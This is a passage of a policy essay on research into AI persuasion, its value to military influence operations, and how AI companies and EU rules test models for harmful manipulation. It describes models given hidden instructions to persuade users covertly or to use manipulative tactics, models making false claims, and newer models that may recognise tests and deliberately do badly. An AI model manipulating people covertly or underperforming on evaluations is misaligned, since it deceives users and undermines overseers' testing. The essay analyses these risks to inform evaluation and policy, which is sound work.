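Conversation seems to persuade better than a fixed text. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, changed opinions 41 per cent more in conversation than through a 200-word message, and that the larger GPT-4.5 changed them 52 per cent more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear gain from interaction in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, but their study was smaller. Leaflets, broadcasts and most social media posts are fixed texts, so a military that wanted the larger effects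 would have to get its audience to reply.

### Whether tailoring helps

Green's argument that cognitive warfare is new rests on the claim that messages tailored to individuals change more minds. The best-known evidence is from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people hold short debates with either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received a profile of the person they were debating, including details such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had the profile. People who debated it then had 81 per cent higher odds of ending up more in agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human who had no profile of them.

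In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error in that result. After the correction, the gap between GPT-4 with a profile and GPT-4 without one was no longer statistically significant, so the result does not show that the profile made GPT-4 more persuasive. The study is probably too small to determine whether it did.

Studies with larger samples suggest that tailoring messages to the individual adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving a model information about the person, including training it on personal data. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than one point. Argyle and colleagues found that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

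This weakens both Green's case and SOCOM's hope of influencing a critic by studying their profile, but it refutes neither. The researchers used survey answers, whereas stolen medical or financial records might reveal a debt or a fear that an operator could exploit. Personal data can also help an operator choose whom to approach, even if it does little to improve the message.

### General progress or training aimed at persuasion

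If persuasive power comes mostly from general progress in AI, companies will build persuasive models whether or not any military wants them. If it comes mostly from training aimed at persuasion, a company can decline to do that training, but a military or its contractor could do it on an existing model without the company's help.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested these possibilities separately. To isolate the effect of scale, they gave open-weight models of very different sizes the same basic training in conversation. To test training aimed at persuasion, they trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the second model selected the one to send. Other tests changed only the chatbot's instructions.

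| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Scoring model added to open-weight Llama models | 2.3 |
| Scoring model added to commercial models such as GPT-4.5 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to argue from facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
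| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The largest difference in persuasiveness is between two versions of GPT-4o thought to be about the same size. OpenAI had changed the model's later training, and the newer version persuaded people more. Outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed or whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive. A developer could therefore make a model much more persuasive by accident while training it for something else, such as more detailed answers.

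Training for persuasion helped weak models most. A small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, went from about 6 points to about 9 with the scoring model and did at least as well as the August 2024 GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that "very small, widely-available models" can match "massive, proprietary AI systems" after such tuning.

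The small model had help from a frontier company, because its scoring model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had customised through OpenAI's service. They trained the scoring model on tens of thousands of conversations with British participants. A contractor working without a frontier company's help would need a different scoring model and, for a foreign audience, probably new data.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, relied less on a frontier company. They trained a small open-weight model to write persuasive texts and tested it with 835 people in the United States. The extra training increased attitude change by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest but noticeable amount. The results should be read with some caution because GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text in the same experiment, which differs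 from the findings of most other studies.

A contractor may not need a specially trained model. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared Claude Sonnet 5 with DeepSeek V3.2, an unmodified open-weight Chinese model, in a single conversation about economic policy. Claude moved people by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek by 0.56, about two-thirds as much, though both estimates are imprecise.

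Using a scoring model to choose among draft replies made commercial models little more persuasive, perhaps because the drafts were so similar. A company with full control of its own model might gain more by retraining it, but these experiments did not test that. Telling a model to argue from facts increased persuasiveness more than the scoring model did, and any customer can give that instruction if the company permits the use and the model does not refuse.

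In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had seven commercial models argue with Americans about the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. They noted only one case in thousands of conversations where a model refused to take its assigned side. A military customer would therefore not have needed a special version without refusals for ordinary political argument. The models might have refused more often if asked to impersonate someone or target a named critic.

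### Whether newer models persuade better

Chen and his co-authors conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. In 2025 they ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, the models raised support for an immigration policy by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, their effect was about 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for a campaign advertisement tested in earlier research. That research, which used an older version of Claude, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

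The comparison with advertisements is useful because campaigns pay for them, but it is unequal because the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the chatbot typed more than 600 words in a typical conversation. The evidence of progress over time is also indirect, because it comes from experiments with different participants and tasks. Only a model named Grok 4 was in both 2025 experiments, and its effect fell from about 15 points to 12. The change in set-up could have hidden or exaggerated an improvement in the other models.

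General ability also doesn't reliably predict which model will persuade best. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 19 points, followed by GPT-5 at 16, Gemini 3 at 15 and Grok 4 at 12. But when Chen and colleagues told the models to rely on information, GPT-5's effect dropped from 20 points to 11, while Claude's and Grok's rose. The same instruction can therefore make one model more persuasive and another less so, and a military that changed suppliers would have to test its instructions again.

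*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive recent models are. It compared several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders who could win up to £1,000. The humans included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) who helped choose the topics and had paid time to research them. The models' persuasive effect exceeded the debaters' by 4.6 points, professional canvassers' by 5.9 and ordinary people's by 8.2. In the first two experiments, no human persuader reliably beat the models' average.

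The models won largely because they wrote more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made a model write at human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

Joint Special Operations Command wanted fake personas that neither people nor computers could identify. To pass as human, a persona would have to send short messages at a human pace, which would remove most of what made the models better than experts. It could still do about as well as a coached champion debater, and one operator could run many such personas, so the military would gain more from cheap labour than from unusual eloquence.

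### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive models tended to make the most factual claims. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims became less reliable as the models made more of them. When told to argue from information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in only 62 per cent of its claims, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

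The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 per cent of the AI's claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across the experiments.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of saying more. When Hackenburg and his co-authors told a large Llama model to invent evidence, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. In the debater experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. A military could therefore add fact-checking and perhaps lose little persuasive effect, although checking every reply would slow the system down.

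A military would have good reason to care whether a persuasive model is accurate. The Joint Chiefs warn about lost credibility, and Krewson and Clarke want NATO's campaigns to rely mostly on true statements. A system whose claims were false 30% of the time would soon embarrass whoever ran it. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that errors were especially common when chatbots supported right-wing positions, so the risk may depend on which side the model has to argue.

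These results are also hard to classify as harmful manipulation. A model that overwhelms people with factual claims, some of them false, can mislead them without exploiting any emotional weakness, so a test designed to detect appeals to fear or loneliness could miss it.

### From opinions to actions

Military planners usually want people to do something, such as surrender or report insurgents. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested real behaviour with 14,779 adults in Britain. A model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person to sign a genuine petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. People counted as signatories only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment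 and 19.7 in another.

Arguing from information changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A combination of techniques, including emotional appeals and getting people to plan when they would act, increased signing by 23.7 points. The researchers detected no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but they could have missed a weak one because they compared only 15 conditions in the first experiment and eight in the second.

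In the same study, the models mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but mostly got signatures from people who already agreed. If this holds in war, a model would be better at getting a friendly villager to report an insurgent than at getting a loyal soldier to desert. A company that tests only whether its model changes opinions could therefore underestimate what the model can get sympathisers to do.

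The result was similar for donations in the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are real actions, but they involve almost no risk.

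### How long the effects last

Most of the change fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. About a third of the shift remained when they contacted American participants again some weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

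In the longest follow-up so far, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the expert experiments after five to ten months. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

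An effect that lasts for months suggests that participants were not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Whether this durability is useful depends on the operation. A campaign to change how a country sees an alliance needs lasting effects or repeated contact, while an operation to make a unit hesitate for one night needs only an immediate effect.

### From one conversation to a whole population

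In these experiments, the researchers pay everyone in the treatment group to talk to the model. Velez and colleagues instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version of the AI with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

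Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about one percentage point, which could be chance, while a single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, covert persuasion had a real effect, but it was only about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

One reason was that four participants in ten never saw the policy mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen an issue that comes up easily in talk about money and work, and after the first five weeks had added features that encouraged such talk. Those who did see it mentioned changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

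This matters for military demand because only the company that runs a popular chatbot can give it secret instructions. Governments might in theory want that kind of access to a foreign population, although SOCOM's wish list does not include it. The experiment suggests that a company that gave its chatbot such instructions would risk its customers' trust for very little effect.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on reach. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real campaign. Suppose that a conversation shifts opinion by 10 points, that 1 per cent of the target population has one, and that half the effect lasts. The average shift across the population is then:

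10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05 points

If the points measure the share of people who support something, this is 10,000 people in a country of 20 million adults. In the next table, one figure changes at a time.

| Illustrative case | Effect of a conversation | Share who converse | Share of effect that lasts | Shift across the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 points | 1% | 50% | 0.05 points |
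| Scoring model added | 12.3 points | 1% | 50% | 0.06 points |
| Most persuasive combination | 16 points | 1% | 50% | 0.08 points |
| Effect fades as it did over five to ten months | 10 points | 1% | 15% | 0.015 points |
| Fewer people converse | 10 points | 0.1% | 50% | 0.005 points |
| More people converse | 10 points | 10% | 50% | 0.5 points |

Doubling any of the three figures doubles the result, but some can realistically change more than others. Better models and training might raise the effect of a conversation by half. The share of that effect that lasts can at most double from its starting value. But the share of people who converse could be 0.01 per cent or 10 per cent, a thousandfold difference. In this example, the scoring model adds as much to the result as getting another 23 people in every 10,000 to talk.

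Outside experiments, persuasive AI is likely to reach few people. About 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in one week in September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Users raised the subject in those conversations, whereas a foreign military would have to start the conversation with people who may not want to talk.

The total could be higher than this calculation suggests, because people who change their minds may persuade their friends, and an operator can talk to the same person more than once. The calculation also counts everyone as equally important. If the target is 400 officers and half can be drawn into a conversation, the average shift is 2.5 points, but changing one commander's mind could matter more than that average. A more persuasive model might be worth paying for when the audience is this small.

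### How far this applies to war

Nobody has run an experiment of this kind on enemy soldiers, who differ from the volunteers in ways that mostly make them harder to persuade. The volunteers had agreed to take part for pay and had little reason to think anyone involved wished them harm. An enemy conscript who receives a message from a stranger may delete it or report it to an officer.

Trust in the source appears to matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Soldiers who suspect that a message comes from the enemy have a much stronger reason to discount it. A covert operator could hide the source, but might lose all influence over its audience if the source were exposed.

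Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, which cautions that the results may not carry over to real politics. Knowing the AI's aim could make people more guarded, or it could make them listen politely to an argument they would otherwise ignore. The experiments do not show how persuasive a model would be if it posed as a friend or a fellow soldier.

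Another weakness is that most participants lived in Britain or the United States and read the arguments in English. Models may be less fluent in the languages that matter to a military and less accurate about local politics. In the study from NATO's centre in Riga, for example, models classified Russian texts less accurately than English ones. Success in persuading people about British housing policy is therefore weak evidence that models could persuade villagers in the Sahel or officers in a Chinese garrison.

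The experiments also usually had no opponent. A participant heard one side for ten minutes and then answered the question, whereas in a real conflict the other side replies, censors the message or punishes people who repeat it. The debates run by Salvi and colleagues hint at how resistance affects persuasion. Participants had to argue for an assigned side, and in most conditions they ended up more committed to it than before.

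The hardest inference to make is from a change in opinion to a wartime decision. A soldier may come to believe that the war is lost and still not surrender, because his officers would shoot him, because his family would suffer, or because he does not want to abandon his friends. None of the experiments involved a choice like this.

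## How AI companies test their models for dangerous persuasion

AI companies also run persuasion experiments, but they do so to learn whether a model needs more safeguards before release, whereas academics want to know how much a conversation changes people's views. The companies' tests limit what a military can get only if a persuasive model can fail them and failing restricts sales to governments as well as to the public.

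### From a test result to a release decision

A company first describes a severe harm, then sets a threshold at the minimum ability a model would need to cause it. It also sets a somewhat lower warning level, because the next model may improve a good deal before anyone runs the full tests again. Testers try to get the model's strongest performance, for example by giving it a list of manipulative techniques, since someone misusing it would do the same.

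In a hypothetical example, reading a set of leaflets changes the minds of 30 people in 100 about an investment, and a company sets its warning level at 60 and its threshold at 70. If a model changes 45 minds, the company releases it with the usual safeguards. If the next model changes 62, specialists investigate how close it is to causing the harm. If a later one changes 75, then before releasing it the company has to add safeguards and show that they reduce the risk enough.

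Testing a model against a threshold works only if the threshold marks a real danger and the test resembles the way the harm would happen. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on the documents that companies publish with new models, argues that an outside reader should be able to follow each step from the behaviour a company measured to its safety claim, its safeguards and the remaining risk. That is hard for persuasion because nobody knows how many changed minds would amount to a disaster.

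### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 22 September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under version 3.0 of the framework (Google, 2025), a model reaches this one if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

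"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the threshold even if existing chatbots are just as manipulative. Google labels the threshold exploratory. The framework does not name the high-stakes contexts or quantify severe harm.

Version 3.1, published in April as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the same wording. It recommends stronger security for models at this level, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups who might steal or tamper with them. It also introduces "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but not severe, which Google set for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation. A model that could do significant but not severe harm by manipulating people would therefore trigger nothing under this framework, although Google's other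 safety rules would still apply.

If a model reaches the warning level, Google assesses how close it is to the threshold and draws up a response. If it reaches the threshold itself, Google must do three things before releasing it outside the company:

- develop safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, closing accounts and verifying who the users are;
- write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable;
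- get approval from an internal governance body.

Google could still release a model that reaches the threshold, and it can keep developing the model and using it internally. In judging the remaining risk, Google may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. A Chinese open-weight model could meet that description. Military officials use a similar argument to justify influence work when they say that rivals already have the capability.

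### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's researchers published their test methods in March 2026 in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

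About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to win them over to one side. The researchers also told Gemini to use manipulative tactics with half of this group, and not to deceive anyone or invent information with the other half.

The researchers measured efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy covered whether people changed sides, became more committed to their existing view, or acted on it by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Propensity was the share of Gemini's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. A second language model counted these tactics only in the conversations about policy.

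The table shows what share of the people who started on the other side switched. The percentages come from counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Subject | Read cards | Talked to Gemini, no instruction to manipulate | Talked to Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, notes that Gemini was least effective on health. This is true relative to the cards, but when the researchers told Gemini to manipulate, more people changed sides on health than on policy. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, which left Gemini less room to outperform them. Participants also found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because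 of its built-in safeguards. The result is therefore poor evidence that people are harder to manipulate about their health.

Gemini's success in one subject did not predict its success in another. Results also differed by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions or spend money in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them became more committed to their original view. These results are probably an even weaker guide to military persuasion, since choosing a health supplement has little in common with deciding whether to desert.

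Telling Gemini to manipulate people raised the share of its replies that used manipulative tactics from 8.8 per cent to 30.3 per cent. On policy and finance, however, this made little difference to how many people changed sides. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while maligning a group of people and casting doubt on institutions or the media were associated with more. These are correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the difference. Still, the results suggest that forbidding manipulative tactics would leave a model with most of its persuasive power, and that a commander would gain little by ordering a model to frighten people.

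Efficacy is also an awkward measure of manipulation, because it counts honest persuasion as well. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call it "persuasive efficacy".

Cheaper tests that use simulated users may also be misleading. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users, Gemini, told to use manipulative tactics, did so in 64.5 per cent of replies, about twice the rate with real people. A company that relied on simulated conversations could badly misjudge how often its model uses these tactics, and would not learn for certain whether they work.

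### Results for Gemini models

Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 after a smaller test with 610 people in Britain. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot and 189 read cards, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The model influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold or come near the warning level.

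Google's account of the test does not give the score that would have triggered the warning, so outsiders cannot check how close the model came to it. The lack of a significant difference also does not show that the two models were equally persuasive, because a test of this size could easily miss a modest improvement.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help a user reach a decision. Google said it would keep monitoring this, but based its verdict mainly on how well the manipulation worked. That is reasonable for a misuse threshold, since someone misusing a model can tell it to manipulate and cares whether that works. But a model could become more manipulative with ordinary users without coming any closer to the threshold.

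Researchers outside the AI companies have also tested whether models will try to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus almost always tried to persuade when asked to argue for controversial or conspiratorial claims, but did so less often on clearly harmful topics. In a later round of tests, the GPT and Claude models did better and Gemini did worse.

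In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, its most capable models at the time, had not reached any tracked or critical level. Google has since released the Gemini 4 generation, including the model it introduced on 28 October as its strongest (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). The August result therefore doesn't show how well Google's best current models manipulate people.

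Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers, in its section on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately did badly. Tests for manipulation have the same weakness, because a model that recognises an experiment might use fewer manipulative tactics than it would with real users.

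### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk of its models but later stopped. Under its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, persuasion was one of four categories of severe risk, and OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category. In the GPT-4o system card of August 2024, persuasion was the only category OpenAI rated above low.

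OpenAI's testers compared GPT-4o's articles and conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons, which put it just inside OpenAI's medium range for persuasion risk. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models rated medium. It later gave the same rating to o1, a model trained to reason before answering, partly by comparing its arguments with human replies on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds.

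In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework to track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not belong on the list and said it would deal with it in three other ways:

- the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave;
- restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying;
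- investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

None of these measures requires OpenAI to find out before launch how persuasive a new model is, or sets a level of persuasive ability at which it would delay a release. The Model Spec governs how a model answers, the restrictions govern what customers may do, and the investigations begin only after someone has started using the product.

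The reasons OpenAI gave for dropping its persuasion threshold concern the kind of harm, not any particular customer. The timing might still suggest military pressure, because OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million two months later. But Google won a similar contract that July and added its manipulation threshold in September, which would be hard to explain if Pentagon money were pushing companies to drop such thresholds.

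### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

In an experiment published in 2024, Anthropic found that arguments written by Claude 3 Opus, its best model at the time, were about as persuasive as arguments written by humans. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its thresholds for severe risk, Anthropic acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but left persuasion out of its formal commitments because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Its misuse investigations of September 2026 show what some customers did with its models, but they cannot replace testing before release.

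xAI, the maker of Grok, does assess manipulation before release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among three dual-use capabilities, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons only. The gap matters more for a company that publishes open-weight models, as Meta did with Llama, because it cannot add safeguards later.

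| Company | Persuasion or manipulation in its severe-risk rules | Tests or investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Exploratory threshold since September 2025 | Experiments with people, and counts of manipulative tactics |
| OpenAI | Tracked until April 2025 | Comparisons with human writers, then investigations of misuse |
| Anthropic | Left out of its October 2024 policy | An experiment in 2024, and investigations of misuse |
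| xAI | Assessed as a dual-use capability in April 2026 | Assessment before release |
| Meta | Left out of its February 2025 framework | None required by that framework |

The gap in testing is larger for Chinese open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven companies, lists no chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek's R1. A company that publishes no such tests is unlikely to have tested persuasion thoroughly. A Chinese police unit tried out R1, among other models, for its influence campaigns.

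### Models that persuade other models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, includes persuasion and manipulation in its framework for severe risks. Its researchers first tested models on people, using nine controversial topics, and found that more capable models generally persuaded better. Weaker models sometimes made participants more committed to their original view. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) reports how well ten newer models could persuade another AI model.

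In one test, the ten models tried to reverse the other model's attitude and succeeded in 82 to 99 per cent of conversations, though any movement in the intended direction counted as success. In the other test, they tried to change how the model voted and succeeded in 65 to 94 per cent of cases.

The models ranked differently on the two tests. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, came last at changing attitudes but first at changing votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first place on attitudes but came sixth or lower on votes. A smaller open-weight model from ByteDance changed votes 92 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A company that ran only one of these tests could therefore misjudge which model to worry about.

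Liu and colleagues think models give in so easily because developers train them to please users. If so, the simulated societies that SOCOM wants would be a poor substitute for people, because they would make a weak message look strong.

The results are more directly useful if the target is a machine, such as the software that filters reports for a headquarters. Liu and colleagues made two open-weight models harder to persuade by training them on records of how people resist persuasion and then rewarding them for holding their position. The average shift in opinion fell by about 60 per cent in the smaller model and by about half in the larger one.

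This is defensive work that a military could buy without acquiring a persuasive model. But a similar method could train the persuading model, if a developer rewarded it each time it persuaded the other model. It might then learn to exploit the weaknesses of AI models without becoming better at persuading people.

### The European code of practice

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

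The code's description of harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. That description is closer to what SOCOM and NATO have asked for than Google's wording is, which concerns what happens as people interact with a model.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the list of risks, and Meta refused to sign. Because OpenAI signed, it has to assess its most capable models in Europe for manipulation, even though it removed persuasion from its own framework. Company rules have begun to follow the code's list. For example, METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, has put online a developer's safety framework that uses the same four categories.

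The code leaves companies to work out how to test for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that European rules define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, which researchers cannot ethically cause in an experiment. Their own experiments used small stakes and invented products, so they had to judge what the results meant for severe harm. Signatories report their assessments to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see the details. The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, which limits what the code can do about a defence customer.

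### Whether persuasion belongs among severe risks

The first argument for leaving persuasion out is that its harm comes slowly. A dangerous virus may do irreversible harm before anyone notices its release, while a propaganda campaign usually needs weeks or months, during which platforms can close accounts and journalists can expose the source. Google partly agrees, and recommends only moderate security for a highly manipulative model because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. The experiments also support this argument, since most of a conversation's effect on people's opinions fades within months.

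It is also hard to decide where to set a threshold. OpenAI used to compare its models with human persuaders, and by 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues had found that AI models out-argued even champion debaters. By that standard, models should already have passed the threshold, yet the known influence operations still have trouble finding an audience. A threshold low enough to include current models would also include a chatbot that talks people out of smoking. A usage policy can allow that chatbot while forbidding election fraud, but a threshold for ability applies equally to both.

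But some decisions are quick and final. Voters cannot take back their votes when the effect of a conversation wears off a month later. An officer who holds fire for one night because of a false message may lose a battle. The argument from speed is sound for slow changes in public opinion but weak for decisions like these, which NATO had in mind for its 2026 competition.

A company can also easily change or waive its usage policies for a military customer, perhaps without the public hearing about it. A published test result would still be valid after such a change, and would at least show legislators and employees what the company was handing over.

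Regular tests could also catch accidental gains in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues may have found one in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI was still tracking persuasion as a risk category at that time, so tracking it does not guarantee that a company will notice such a change or tell the public. Without regular tests, though, a company would probably have to learn about the change from academics.

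On balance, OpenAI had good reasons to doubt a hard threshold but weaker ones to stop tracking persuasion altogether. A company can measure persuasion before each major release and publish the result without promising to stop at a particular score. Google's studies show this is feasible, at least for a company that can recruit thousands of participants.

### Coordinated campaigns and government customers

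A state that runs thousands of accounts could do harm even if each message were mediocre. Google's studies do not cover this. Akbulut and colleagues state that they tested the model only as the manipulator in a conversation, not as a tool for producing material for an influence campaign. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google also had outside testers send about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy. The testers found few overtly harmful answers, but most messages in a competent campaign would look harmless individually.

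The Shanghai framework comes somewhat closer. It includes a category for collusion, in which several AI agents work together and impersonate people, but to steal money or sensitive information rather than to change what a population believes. King writes that Google DeepMind will next study audio, video and images, as well as models that act on their own. Researchers could design a test of such models to include running accounts.

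Google's work on cyberattacks suggests a better approach. Its specialists took more than ten damaging attacks from the past 15 years, broke each into stages, and estimated what each stage cost and how far AI could reduce that cost. Researchers could do the same for influence operations, with stages such as studying an audience, inventing personas, writing posts, answering replies and avoiding detection. They could start from documented cases such as the French agency's 70 fake news sites. This kind of test would detect savings in labour, which are the main benefit AI has brought to influence operations so far and which experiments that measure changes in people's opinions cannot detect.

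The companies' frameworks are even less suited to judging a government customer. Google's framework defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" but does not specify who counts as one. It mostly refers to states as attackers who might want a model's cyber abilities, or as authorities that Google would warn about a dangerous model. Google could decide that a government customer was a threat actor, but the framework does not require it to consider whether one is.

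Several of the safeguards would probably benefit a military customer. A defence ministry would pass the user verification that keeps out impostors. Google treats small, private releases as lower risk and may allow them without a full assessment, although a contract covering a whole department is unlikely to count as small. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report also lists "trusted access" as a safeguard. If Google extended such a scheme to persuasion, it would be more likely to treat a military as a trusted user than as a possible misuser.

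A military might also ask for a version of a model that refuses less. Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google repeats its full assessment when a new version has meaningfully greater abilities. Removing refusals doesn't necessarily increase a model's abilities, so it might not lead to a new assessment. The framework also treats any model below every threshold as safe enough to deploy, regardless of the customer.

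## What usage policies and laws say about influence operations

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid ordinary customers from running covert influence campaigns. Both also reserve the right to give governments different terms, most of which are secret. The public rules are therefore a good guide to what a contractor with an ordinary business account may do, but not to what SOCOM may do under its own contract.

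### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

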